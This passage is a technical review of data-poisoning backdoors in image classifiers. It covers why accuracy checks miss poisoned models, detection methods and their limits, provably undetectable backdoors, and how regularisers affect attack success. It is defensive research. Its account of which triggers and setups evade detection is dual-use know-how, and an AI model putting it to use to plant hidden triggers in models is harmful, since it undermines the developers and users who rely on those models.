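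Their proposed explanation is that most search methods favour networks that learn fast, because they save computation by judging candidates early in training. In networks that learn fast, the loss changes smoothly as the weights change, and different images push the weights in similar directions. Before training, this push varied less than a hundredth as much between images in the searched networks as in the others. Smoothness also helps an attacker who optimises a trigger step by step, which is a good reason to doubt that the result applies to a fixed black square.

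In one test, Pang and colleagues poisoned the data without a trigger, by giving 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels. The searched networks lost about 4 percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. Networks that fit false labels readily might also learn a backdoor from fewer images, but the experiment didn't measure that. One of the ten architectures was drawn at random from the same set of possible layouts, and it behaved differently from the other nine under the backdoor attack. Pang and colleagues infer that the preference for fast learners is to blame, not the building blocks, but a single random architecture is weak evidence for this.

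A direct test would train NasNet and ResNet-50 from scratch with the same settings, on data poisoned with the same fixed triggers, and compare how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor each network. Until such a test is done, there is no good reason to regard NasNet as safer or more dangerous than ResNet-50 under data poisoning. A separate risk is that someone publishes an architecture deliberately designed to be vulnerable. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) describes using automated search to find such architectures, which an attacker can exploit without poisoned data.

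### Choosing a model

A developer choosing between ordinary convolutional networks should decide based on accuracy and cost, because the published differences in vulnerability are too unstable to guide the choice. An attacker may need more poisoned images to backdoor a smaller network. This helps the defender if the attacker can contribute only a few images, but the attacker can often compensate with a larger or more conspicuous trigger.

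Freezing most of the layers offers limited protection. It helped AlexNet greatly, and it probably makes faint triggers harder to learn, but three of the four networks that Abad and colleagues tested still learned a simple square trigger with few trainable layers. The protection also depends on clean pretrained weights, because freezing may well preserve any backdoor they already contain.

Published results on ResNet-18 are not enough to show that a defence will work on a transformer. Anyone deploying a transformer should check whether the chosen defence has worked on transformers, against both patch and image-wide triggers.

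A developer who wants to consider backdoor vulnerability when choosing an architecture should compare the candidates on the developer's own data. The networks should first reach clean accuracies within a point or two of each other, and each needs a matching copy trained without poison. The comparison should then use several poison rates, since two networks can look identical or completely different at a single rate, depending on the rate chosen. The resistance point is a suitable summary. With Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's audit on CIFAR-10, measuring it for three networks the size of ResNet-18 would take about half a day per trigger. One audit gives only one estimate per network, and a difference of less than a factor of two could easily be chance. The only way to tell is to repeat the audit with newly drawn poison.

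## Why accuracy checks miss a poisoned model

A developer who hasn't tested the training pipeline by deliberately planting poison in it usually has only the model's accuracy to judge by. Accuracy hardly changes when the training data contain a backdoor, and most of the changes that do occur are too small to measure on an ordinary validation set.

### The accuracy figures

Truong and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on two validation sets. The poisoned set came from the poisoned data and had poisoned images at the same rate as in training, while the clean set came from the trusted data. Each cell below gives accuracy on the poisoned set, accuracy on the clean set and attack success, in percent, before any retraining.

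| Dataset and trigger | ResNet-50 | NasNet | NasNet-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, fixed square | 89 / 88 / 75 | 87 / 87 / 65 | 81 / 83 / 33 |
| Flowers, random square | 87 / 87 / 64 | 87 / 87 / 58 | 80 / 83 / 15 |
| Flowers, sine wave | 85 / 87 / 24 | 85 / 87 / 18 | 79 / 81 / 14 |
| Flowers, low-variance | 87 / 89 / 26 | 85 / 87 / 6 | 80 / 83 / 12 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed square | 73 / 74 / 74 | 93 / 93 / 74 | 86 / 87 / 67 |
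| CIFAR-10, random square | 74 / 74 / 61 | 92 / 92 / 53 | 85 / 86 / 43 |
| CIFAR-10, sine wave | 69 / 69 / 90 | 92 / 93 / 63 | 86 / 87 / 79 |
| CIFAR-10, low-variance | 74 / 74 / 55 | 92 / 93 / 6 | 85 / 86 / 16 |

The two accuracies in a cell differ by 0 to 3 points, while attack success ranges from 6% to 90%. On CIFAR-10, NasNet scored 93% on clean images whether it was poisoned with the fixed square or the low-variance pattern, but the square worked 74% of the time and the pattern 6%. Nobody could tell from the accuracy which model had the working backdoor.

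These models were all poisoned, so the table can't show how much the poison lowered their accuracy. The 2023 experiments by Abad and colleagues can, because they included five clean models for each combination of dataset and network. The table for these experiments gives average accuracy on clean images, in percent. The spread is the standard deviation between the clean models.

| Dataset | Network | No poison | Spread | 0.5% poisoned | 2% poisoned | Change at 2% |
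|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AlexNet | 98.50 | 0.19 | 98.41 | 98.31 | −0.19 |
| MNIST | GoogLeNet | 98.75 | 0.12 | 98.67 | 98.58 | −0.17 |
| MNIST | ResNet-152 | 98.83 | 0.18 | 98.64 | 98.19 | −0.64 |
| MNIST | VGG-19 | 99.09 | 1.17 | 99.22 | 99.30 | +0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 85.17 | 0.37 | 84.89 | 84.40 | −0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 92.54 | 0.15 | 92.38 | 92.18 | −0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 96.88 | 0.14 | 96.68 | 96.56 | −0.32 |
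| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 93.02 | 0.47 | 92.87 | 92.77 | −0.25 |
| TinyImageNet | AlexNet | 21.73 | 0.61 | 21.60 | 20.89 | −0.84 |
| TinyImageNet | GoogLeNet | 70.07 | 0.17 | 70.02 | 69.79 | −0.28 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-152 | 83.96 | 0.19 | 82.90 | 81.90 | −2.06 |
| TinyImageNet | VGG-19 | 72.66 | 0.23 | 72.60 | 72.33 | −0.33 |

Including the two intermediate poison rates, the study has 48 average accuracies for poisoned models, and 44 of them are less than a point below the clean average. The other four are all for ResNet-152 on TinyImageNet. Abad and colleagues suggest that this network lost more accuracy because it was the most accurate one on that dataset, so even a small change in the data affected it. But ResNet-152 was also the most accurate network on CIFAR-10, where it lost only 0.32 points, so the explanation is doubtful. The averages also combine successful attacks with failed ones,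 which were common on TinyImageNet, so they don't show how much accuracy a model loses when the backdoor works.

### Why accuracy barely moves

The attacker changes only a few images, about 2% of the training set in the Flowers experiments. Losing a tenth of the rose images from training makes a network only slightly worse at recognising roses.

The backdoor also acts on pictures that a clean test set doesn't contain. Clean accuracy is an average over ordinary photographs, and practically none of them has a black square of that size in that place. The model's answers to pictures with the square therefore don't affect the average, and adding more clean test images doesn't change that. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) require that the inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor be vanishingly rare in the normal data. Triggers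 that are everyday objects, such as sunglasses, are a partial exception because they may appear in some test images, but a few extra mistakes on those images look like any other mistakes.

Many developers don't have a clean test set at all. They set aside part of the data they collected, and if those data are poisoned, so is the validation set. A sunflower with a black square then has the label "rose" in the validation set too, and a model that answers "rose" gets a point for it. With $a$ for accuracy on clean images, $s$ for attack success and $p$ for the overall poison rate, accuracy on the poisoned validation set is

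$$a_{\text{poisoned}} = (1-p)\,a + p\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a - a_{\text{poisoned}} = p\,(a - s)$$

Suppose 2% of the data is poisoned ($p$) and the model's accuracy on clean data is 87% ($a$). Its accuracies on the clean and poisoned data differ by 0.24 points if the trigger works 75% of the time ($s$), and by 1.74 points if it never works. The check is therefore more likely to expose a failed attack than a successful one. If $s$ is larger than $a$, the poisoned model even scores slightly higher on the poisoned data than on clean data.

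The Flowers results roughly fit this. For ResNet-50 and NasNet, the two squares had success rates between 58% and 75%, and accuracy was on average a quarter of a point higher on the poisoned set than on the clean one. The sine wave and the low-variance pattern had success rates between 6% and 26%, and accuracy was 2 points lower on the poisoned set in all four cases. The 2 to 3 point gaps for NasNet-Mobile are larger than the formula allows, so they must be partly due to something else, most likely chance.

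A developer who tunes the learning rate or stopping point by accuracy on poisoned validation data will slightly favour settings under which the network learns the backdoor.

### How small a drop anyone can see

The Flowers validation sets had about 645 images (poisoned) and 161 images (clean). For a model with accuracy $a$, the 95% interval from $n$ test images is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

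At 88% accuracy, the interval is ±2.5 points for 645 images and ±5 points for 161. A one-point drop is six or seven more wrong answers in the larger set and one or two more in the smaller. The developer would need about 4,000 test images, nearly the whole Flowers dataset, to narrow the interval to ±1 point.

Even a precise accuracy measurement needs a baseline. The natural one is the same network trained on clean data, but a developer with enough trusted data to train that network would simply deploy it. Published accuracies for the same network are a poor substitute, because differences in training can affect accuracy much more than the poison does, as ResNet-50's poor accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests. Nobody would notice the drop of a point or less that a backdoor causes among differences that large.

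### When closer checks of accuracy would work

A larger test set helps only up to a point. With 10,000 images the interval shrinks to about ±0.6 points, but accuracy also varies between clean training runs. On CIFAR-10, the clean models of Abad and colleagues had standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.47 points, depending on the network, and poisoning 0.5% of the images lowered average accuracy by 0.15 to 0.28 points. In a single model, a loss of that size can't be distinguished from normal variation between runs. The 2-point loss of ResNet-152 on TinyImageNet is about ten times the spread between clean runs, so a developer with a large test set and several clean models trained the same way would notice it.

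Checking accuracy for each class separately can also miss a successful attack. Although the attacker takes real images from only one class, splitting the test set leaves few images for measuring the effect on that class. The clean Flowers set has about 30 roses, which gives an interval of about ±12 points. The poisoned set has about 118 images labelled "rose", of which 12 are false. If the model correctly classifies 88% of the real roses and classifies 9 of the 12 false ones as "rose", its accuracy on the class is about 87%. If the trigger never works, accuracy falls to about 79%, so this check is also better at finding failed attacks than successful ones. It would catch a successful attack if the developer had hundreds of trusted images per class and the attacker had replaced a large part of the target class.

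Loss curves have the same weakness. Suppose 2% of the images have false labels, and the network gives each of those labels a probability of only 1%. Each of these images then has a loss of about 4.6, and together they add about 0.09 to the average loss. Once the network has learned the trigger, it predicts the false labels easily, so their loss drops and the curve looks normal. Each image's loss over time could be more informative, because a network may learn images with a simple trigger unusually early. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe defences that identify suspicious images during training, but someone who receives a finished model can't use them.

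Very heavy poisoning does lower accuracy. For NasNet on CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target class, Truong and colleagues found that accuracy on the poisoned validation set fell steadily as the poison rate rose, and they attribute this to the shrinking number of real trucks. If false images replaced every truck, the model could not learn what trucks look like, and accuracy on a clean test set would fall by up to ten points. An attacker who patched every image of the target class would risk a similar loss, because the network could recognise the class by the patch alone. But attackers seldom need so much poison, so an accuracy check mostly catches attackers who use more than they need.

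### Methods that look beyond accuracy

A network may give a real rose and a sunflower with a black square the same label for different reasons. If so, their hidden representations (the vectors the network computes just before its final layer) may form separate groups within the class, and a defender with access to the training images can look for a small group that lies apart. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* proposes a check that uses only the model's weights, needs no images and takes about a minute per model. It compares each class's final-layer weights with the weights of the network's earliest layers and flags a class that aligns with them much more strongly than the others do. The check easily detected backdoors made with WaNet and with a trigger that coarsens the image's colours. SSBA was borderline, and the check missed patch triggers entirely. Other defences for transformers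 mostly find patches, so this check could complement them.

**Trigger reconstruction.** The defender can also search, for each class, for a small change that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, that change may be the attacker's trigger or something close to it. According to Abbasi and colleagues, such methods are effective against patches that are the same in every image but work poorly against triggers computed for each image. A related method perturbs clean images slightly until the model misclassifies them, then checks which class comes up most often. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* found that this works less well when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, at most about 5% of the perturbed images were classified as the target class for the patch and WaNet triggers, and some other classes came up about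 as often.

**Tests at run time.** A defender who can only query the model can test each incoming picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's 2026 method divides the picture into regions, paints over one at a time and checks whether the label changes. It skips large regions, since they probably show the main object. It then permanently paints over the regions that changed the label. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five attacks, this lowered attack success from 97.9% to 3.8% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%, a far larger loss of accuracy than poisoning usually causes. Triggers computed for each image still worked 16% of the time. In tests with more complicated triggers, the false-positive rate was between 3% and 6%, which would mean many false alarms in a busy system. Painting over one region takes about six seconds with an image-generating model and 0.02 seconds with a simple algorithm.

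The most extensive government test of such methods is probably TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Competing teams built detectors for finished models, and the organisers tested them on data the teams couldn't see. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main strategies. Analysing the weights was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had a reference set of other models. In large networks, however, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Reconstructing the trigger took much more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew.

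Adapting a good detector for image classifiers to another kind of data, such as text, took significant work even when the general technique stayed the same. The programme also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. Models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these in the same way as a planted trigger. Detecting an exploitable shortcut reveals a real weakness, but it is not evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

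### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors can't be detected with realistic computing power. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the model approves it. Without the key, the bank can't tell the model from an honestly trained one. The paper proves two versions of this result, with different assumptions about what the bank can inspect.

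In one version, the bank can only query the model. The company can then add a backdoor to any classifier with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key holder can produce. As long as the signature scheme is secure, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered and original models give different answers. This result does not cover a bank that can examine the model's weights.

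In the other version, the bank can't detect the backdoor even though it sees the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features (a method that trains a classifier on randomly chosen functions of the input) and networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including lattice problems that some modern cryptography relies on. There is no such proof for deep networks trained on photographs.

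Both versions require the attacker to control training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable, because methods that examine hidden representations already find many of them. The result is a good reason to distrust a finished model from an unknown source, but it doesn't show that looking for a backdoor is pointless when a developer trains a network on scraped pictures.

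Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something more encouraging about poisoning. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A poisoned model whose backdoor works has in effect learned $V$, since anyone can test for the trigger by checking whether the backdoor fires. Write $h(x) = 1$ if it fires. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered images and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, then

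$$\Pr[h(x) \neq V(x)] \leq \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

The attacker produced this model by ordinary training on labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples could repeat the training and recover the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. If a rule were too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker could not plant it by poisoning either.

The proof applies to any type of network, although Kaneko's experiments used language models. Its main assumption is that the defender has examples and knows which of them contain the trigger. A developer with a poisoned training set has images with the trigger but still has to find out which ones they are. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that optimise the poisoned images, as many clean-label attacks do. It shows that an attacker using ordinary poisoning can't keep the trigger secret in the way that cryptography keeps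 a key secret, but it doesn't show that a defender will notice the backdoor.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that finding poisoned images is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Yet a cat with a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, and a dataset could contain a few without any tampering. In another example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a small picture of a tennis ball to a photograph of something else made an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

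This is an argument from examples, not a theorem like those of Goldwasser and colleagues. People also know things about the world that aren't in the dataset. Someone who saw the same hat on a hundred cats would become suspicious. But that person would be relying on an assumption about which pictures are normal, and Khaddaj and colleagues' point is that every defence relies on some such assumption. They sort existing defences by what they assume:

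- **Poisoned and clean images have separable hidden representations.** This holds for many attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence can design one for which it doesn't.
- **The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size.** Reconstruction methods often assume this, and the hat is an example of a trigger that violates it.
- **Poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones.** Some clean-label attacks violate this.
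- **Features that occur in many clean images are enough for good accuracy.** If so, a defender can guarantee that no attack with fewer poisoned images will work. In real datasets, rare features matter too, so the guarantee covers only small amounts of poison unless the developer accepts a less accurate model.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature $\phi$, such as "has a red square", let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on images with that feature after training on exactly $k$ of them. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more:

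$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Performance here means agreement with the label in the dataset, so for poisoned images it measures how well the backdoor works. A black square with a false label should be a very strong feature, because a model can learn it from a few examples, while "grass" or "sky" should be weak. To illustrate the measure, the researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm approximates the measure with less compute and removes the images that contain the strongest feature.

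If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the algorithm will remove clean images and leave the poisoned ones in. Khaddaj and colleagues respond that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one first. That is reasonable if the aim is a model that is hard to fool, but a developer who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data would still get the wrong answer.

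## Regularising the hidden representation

A developer may never notice a backdoor in a finished model, so it would help to train the model in a way that makes backdoors harder to learn. For this purpose, Truong and colleagues tested four regularisers, which are extra terms or steps in training that restrict what the network can learn. One of them, the soft nearest neighbours loss, lowered the average attack success rate from 82% to 51%. But the formula printed in their paper has the opposite effect to the original, so it is unclear which version produced the result.

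All four act at the end of the network. From the hidden representation $h(x)$ of an image $x$, which has 2,048 values in ResNet-50, the final layer computes one score per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W h(x) + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the label in the training data. Three of the regularisers add a second term $R$ with a weight $w$:

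$$\text{loss} = -\log p_y + w R$$

The fourth, manifold mixup, adds no term and changes the training examples instead.

### What the experiment found

Truong and colleagues trained 250 ResNet-50 models on Flowers, with the black square as the trigger, many-to-one poisoning and a target-class poison rate of 10%. They tested five conditions (no regulariser, or one of the four regularisers) ten times on each of the five target classes. Each run used a new random sample of poisoned images, and the other settings stayed the same.

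Contrastive loss and logit squeezing also lowered the average attack success rate, but by less than the soft nearest neighbours loss did. Manifold mixup gave no comparable protection. The paper remarks that regularisation can have no effect or even slightly increase attack success, presumably referring to manifold mixup. Clean accuracy stayed the same with manifold mixup and fell slightly with the other three methods. The largest drop occurred with contrastive loss when rose was the target class. The target class hardly affected accuracy but made a large difference to attack success.

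The drop from 82% to 51% is too large to be chance. Success rates lie between 0 and 100%, which limits how much 50 of them can vary around a given average. Even if they varied as much as possible in both conditions, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, well below the 31-point drop.

The benefit to any single model is less certain, because success rates varied considerably more with the soft nearest neighbours loss than with the other regularisers. An average success rate of 51% could mean that the trigger works about half the time in most models, or that some models are nearly immune and others fully backdoored. A developer who trains one model and can't test it with the attacker's trigger wouldn't know how vulnerable that model is.

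The ranking of the four regularisers is also less informative than it looks, because Truong and colleagues don't report the weight $w$ for any of them or how long the regularised models trained. Any regulariser will do little if its weight is small. With early stopping, a regulariser could also have lowered attack success just by ending training before the network had learned the square. The experiment compares four particular settings on one network, one dataset and one trigger.

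### Logit squeezing

Logit squeezing penalises the length of the logit vector:

$$R = \lVert z \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k z_k^2}$$

Small logits produce less confident predictions. With five classes, giving one class a probability of 99% requires its logit to exceed the others by about 6, while 90% requires a lead of 3.6. The penalty therefore discourages confidence regardless of which class ranks first.

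If a picture of a sunflower with a black square is labelled "rose", logit squeezing lowers the network's confidence in "rose" but doesn't favour "sunflower". The attack succeeds whenever "rose" has the highest logit, so halving all the logits wouldn't change the attack success rate. Logit squeezing should therefore give little protection, and the reduction that Truong and colleagues observed probably came from some side effect on training.

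*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced logit squeezing as a defence against adversarial examples. In its MNIST experiments, which also added random noise to the training images, the network classified 86.4% of adversarial examples correctly. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with logit squeezing and found that stronger attacks removed most of the apparent robustness. On MNIST, accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 70.6% under the usual attack settings to 5.0% when the attack took larger steps and started from 10,000 random points. On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack lowered it from 27.0% to 1.7%.

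The attack follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. Squeezing had made the loss so uneven that the attack got stuck, even though harmful changes still existed. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports that squeezing does slightly improve robustness to attacks that don't use gradients.

This masking can't explain the lower attack success in the backdoor experiment, because a poisoner doesn't need the model's gradients. It might hinder a defender, though, because many methods for reconstructing a trigger follow gradients to find it, and that search could also get stuck in a squeezed network. A developer who uses logit squeezing and later inspects the model this way should start the search from many different points.

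### Contrastive loss

Contrastive loss compares two images at a time. It moves their hidden representations closer together if they have the same label and further apart if they don't. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, give the standard form. With $D = \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2$ for the distance between the two representations and $m$ for a fixed margin,

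$$R = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} D^2 & \text{same label} \\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2} \max(0,\, m - D)^2 & \text{different labels} \end{cases}$$

They compare the two cases to springs. A spring between two images with the same label pulls them together. A spring between two images with different labels pushes them apart if they are closer than a distance $m$, and otherwise exerts no force. Without the push, the network could place every image at the same point.

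Truong and colleagues used a different version, in which $n$ is the number of classes and $c$ the margin:

$$R = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{n} D & \text{same label} \\[2pt] \tfrac{n-1}{n} \max(0,\, c - D) & \text{different labels} \end{cases}$$

They cite Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun's *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* for it, but the push in that paper fades gradually with distance and has no margin.

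Because the distance is not squared, the pull has the same strength at any distance. The standard squared form would pull hardest on images far from the rest of their class, such as a mislabelled sunflower.

The weights also make the push much stronger than the pull. With five equal classes and randomly drawn pairs, a fifth of the pairs have the same label and a weight of 0.2 each, while four fifths have different labels and a weight of 0.8 each. The total weight is 0.04 for the pull and 0.64 for the push, which is 16 times as much, at least until the classes are a distance $c$ apart. If the factors were meant to compensate for the rarity of same-label pairs, they are the wrong way round and may be a misprint.

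### Why contrastive loss might hinder the attack

Attack success fell with contrastive loss, and Truong and colleagues don't explain why. The loss should have helped the attacker. The sunflower with the square is labelled "rose", so the loss pulls its hidden representation towards those of real roses and away from those of plain sunflowers, including the unmodified original. To minimise the loss, the network has to change the hidden representation a great deal in response to the square.

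One possible reason is that clean images dominate the loss. With 1.8% of the images poisoned, about 96% of random pairs contain no poisoned image. These pairs train the network to keep the hidden representations of the five kinds of flower far apart. When the attacker later adds a square to a new sunflower, the square has to shift its representation further to reach those of the roses. The heavy weight on pushing representations apart fits this explanation. However, the pairs that contain a poisoned image train the network to produce that same shift.

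Alternatively, a backdoor may normally work without bringing the poisoned images close to the target class. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted the hidden representations of CIFAR-10 networks trained normally on poisoned data. The poisoned images formed a separate group, whether their labels were false or true. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) also found poisoned images well apart from clean images with the same label. The two results agree, although both rely on t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can exaggerate gaps.

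The network can learn to label a sunflower with a square as a rose without representing it like a real rose. It can keep such pictures in a separate region of the hidden representation, and the final layer can assign that region to "rose" as well. Contrastive loss penalises this arrangement because it pulls images with the same label together. The network then has to suppress the sunflower's petals as well as detect the square, which is harder to learn from about 45 examples. But this explanation depends on the pull, and with the printed weights the pull on a poisoned image is about 18 times weaker than the push away from images with other labels. The explanation would be much more convincing if the weights were misprinted.

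The third explanation is that the regulariser weakens training in general, and the network loses the rarest pattern first. The three regularisers that lowered attack success also lowered clean accuracy slightly, while manifold mixup lowered neither. The sizes of the effects fit this explanation less well, since contrastive loss reduced accuracy the most, but the soft nearest neighbours loss reduced attack success the most.

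A few more runs on Flowers could distinguish between these explanations. A tester could train with only the pull or only the push to see which lowers attack success. To check the third explanation, the tester could stop training an unregularised network early, when its clean accuracy matches that of the regularised one. If its attack success is equally low, contrastive loss has no advantage over shorter training.

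### Soft nearest neighbours loss

The soft nearest neighbours loss looks at a whole batch of images at once. For each image $i$, imagine drawing one of the other images in the batch at random, with close ones much more likely than distant ones. The probability of drawing an image with the same label is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert h(x_i) - h(x_j) \rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\lVert h(x_i) - h(x_k) \rVert^2 / T}}$$

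The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) defines the loss as the average of $-\log P_i$ over the batch. The loss is low when most images have neighbours from their own class, so minimising it separates the classes. *σ²R Loss* (2020) gives the same formula and describes the same effect.

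The formula in Truong and colleagues' paper has the images with different labels in the numerator. (It also has a wrong index in the denominator, which is probably a typing error.) With the index corrected, their term for image $i$ is

$$R_i = -\log(1 - P_i)$$

A network that minimises the printed loss mixes the classes. For an image with $P_i = 0.9$, whose neighbours are mostly of its own class, the printed loss is 2.3, while the original loss is only 0.11.

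The printed version may still be what Truong and colleagues intended, because Frosst and colleagues also used their loss to mix classes. They gave it a negative weight, so that training maximised it in the hidden layers while still minimising the cross-entropy. They argue that this makes the network group images by features that several classes share, and that such features help it classify new images. Accuracy rose slightly on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average over 100 runs rose from 89.7% to 89.9%. An automated search that could choose positive or negative weights settled on strongly negative ones.

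There are therefore three ways to use the loss, with different effects on an image of a sunflower with a black square and the label "rose".

| Version | Effect on the classes | Effect on the poisoned sunflower |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula, minimised | separates them | moves it away from plain sunflowers and towards images labelled "rose" |
| Original formula, maximised (Frosst and colleagues) | mixes them | moves it towards plain sunflowers and other flowers |
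| Printed formula, minimised (Truong and colleagues) | mixes them | moves it towards plain sunflowers and other flowers |

The separating version resembles contrastive loss but is more tolerant of a class splitting into several groups. Frosst and colleagues point out that such a split doesn't raise the loss much, as long as each group contains only that class. The poisoned images could then form a group separate from the real roses. Small batches make this harder. With 1.8% of the images poisoned, a poisoned image in a batch of 32 is the only poisoned one 57% of the time, and the only other images labelled "rose" are then about six real roses. This version should therefore do roughly what contrastive loss does, and it's hard to see why it would lower attack success so much more.

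The mixing versions work directly against the backdoor. At first, the network represents a sunflower with a small square much like a plain sunflower. Because the two have different labels, cross-entropy pushes their representations apart, while the mixing term favours keeping them close. The less the square changes the hidden representation, the less information the final layer has for telling the two apart. Real roses also move closer to tulips, but the network has many more images from which to learn that distinction, so clean accuracy should suffer less than the backdoor. This matches the large drop in attack success and the small loss of accuracy.

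The printed version also encourages mixing more strongly than Frosst and colleagues' version once the classes are well separated. This strength can be measured by how fast each term changes with the log of the odds $P_i/(1-P_i)$. The rate is $P_i$ for the printed version and $1 - P_i$ for the original with a weight of $-1$. At $P_i = 0.99$, the printed version is 99 times as strong.

Truong and colleagues also applied their regulariser in an unusual place, the last hidden representation. Frosst and colleagues found that mixing the classes helps in the layers that extract features but not in the last hidden layer, because the final layer needs the classes to be separable there. Strong mixing at that layer would likely damage accuracy, so if Truong and colleagues did use a mixing term, its weight was probably small.

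The size of the drop makes explanations based on separation less likely, but the printed formula may still be a misprint that differs from the code. Anyone using this defence should therefore try both minimising and maximising the loss. Existing implementations of the soft nearest neighbours loss normally follow the original formula, so a developer who minimises it may get the opposite of the effect that lowered attack success to 51%.

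The mixing versions might also explain the wide spread in success rates. Cross-entropy separates the representations of plain and triggered sunflowers, while the regulariser keeps them close, and small differences between runs could decide which effect dominates. If so, the success rates of individual models would cluster near the two extremes. This could be checked in the data from the original 50 runs.

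### Manifold mixup

Manifold mixup trains the final layer on blends of two images. Truong and colleagues took the hidden representations of a pair of images, drew a mixing weight $\gamma$ at random between 0 and 1, and blended the representations and the labels in the same proportion:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \gamma\, h(x) + (1-\gamma)\, h(x'), \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \gamma\, y + (1-\gamma)\, y'$$

The network then has to predict the blended label from the blended representation. For example, it should give rose and tulip a probability of 50% each when the representation is halfway between the two. The aim is for the network to make low-confidence predictions in the empty space between classes.

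The blend leaves the link between the trigger and the target label intact. Let $s$ be the hidden representation of a plain sunflower and $v$ the change that the black square makes to it, so that the poisoned picture has the representation $s + v$ and the label "rose". Suppose the other image in the pair is a clean tulip with representation $t$, and the mixing weight is 0.7. The blend is then

$$0.7\,(s + v) + 0.3\,t = (0.7\,s + 0.3\,t) + 0.7\,v$$

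and its label is 70% "rose" and 30% "tulip". The trigger's signal $v$ and the label "rose" both count 0.7. At a weight of 0.2, both would count 0.2. Whatever the weight, the network receives as much "rose" in the label as there is trigger in the representation, so it can still learn that one predicts the other. Blending also combines the square with all kinds of flowers, which might even make it easier to learn that the rest of the picture doesn't matter.

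Nobody has confirmed this explanation of the result experimentally in Truong and colleagues' models. A simple check would be to take a poisoned model trained with manifold mixup, blend triggered and clean representations at several weights, and see whether the probability of "rose" increases in step with the triggered image's share of the blend.

The argument is also inexact, because probabilities don't change in proportion to logits. To predict 70% "rose" and 30% "tulip", the network needs a difference of only 0.85 between the two logits. Manifold mixup therefore keeps the logits small for both clean and poisoned images, much as logit squeezing does. But it didn't give comparable protection, which is another reason to doubt that low confidence alone weakens a backdoor.

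Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), who invented the method, proved a theorem in *Manifold Mixup* that supports the same conclusion. They assume that the network can place each training image anywhere in the hidden space, and that the number of dimensions in this space is at least the number of classes minus one. Such a network can reduce the manifold mixup loss to zero with a linear final layer. In the solution they construct, an image's label determines its position, except for differences that the final layer ignores. A poisoned sunflower labelled "rose" would be placed with the other images labelled "rose". Reducing the loss to zero therefore means fitting the poisoned training images perfectly too.

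For each batch, Verma and colleagues blend at a randomly chosen layer, possibly the input itself, whereas Truong and colleagues blended only at the last hidden layer in their backdoor experiment. The simple sum above holds only at that last layer. Blending earlier sends the weakened trigger through many further layers, which don't respond in proportion to its strength. A square at 30% strength might not register at all, although the label would still be 30% "rose". The sum also doesn't describe data augmentation that blends whole pictures or pastes a piece of one into another.

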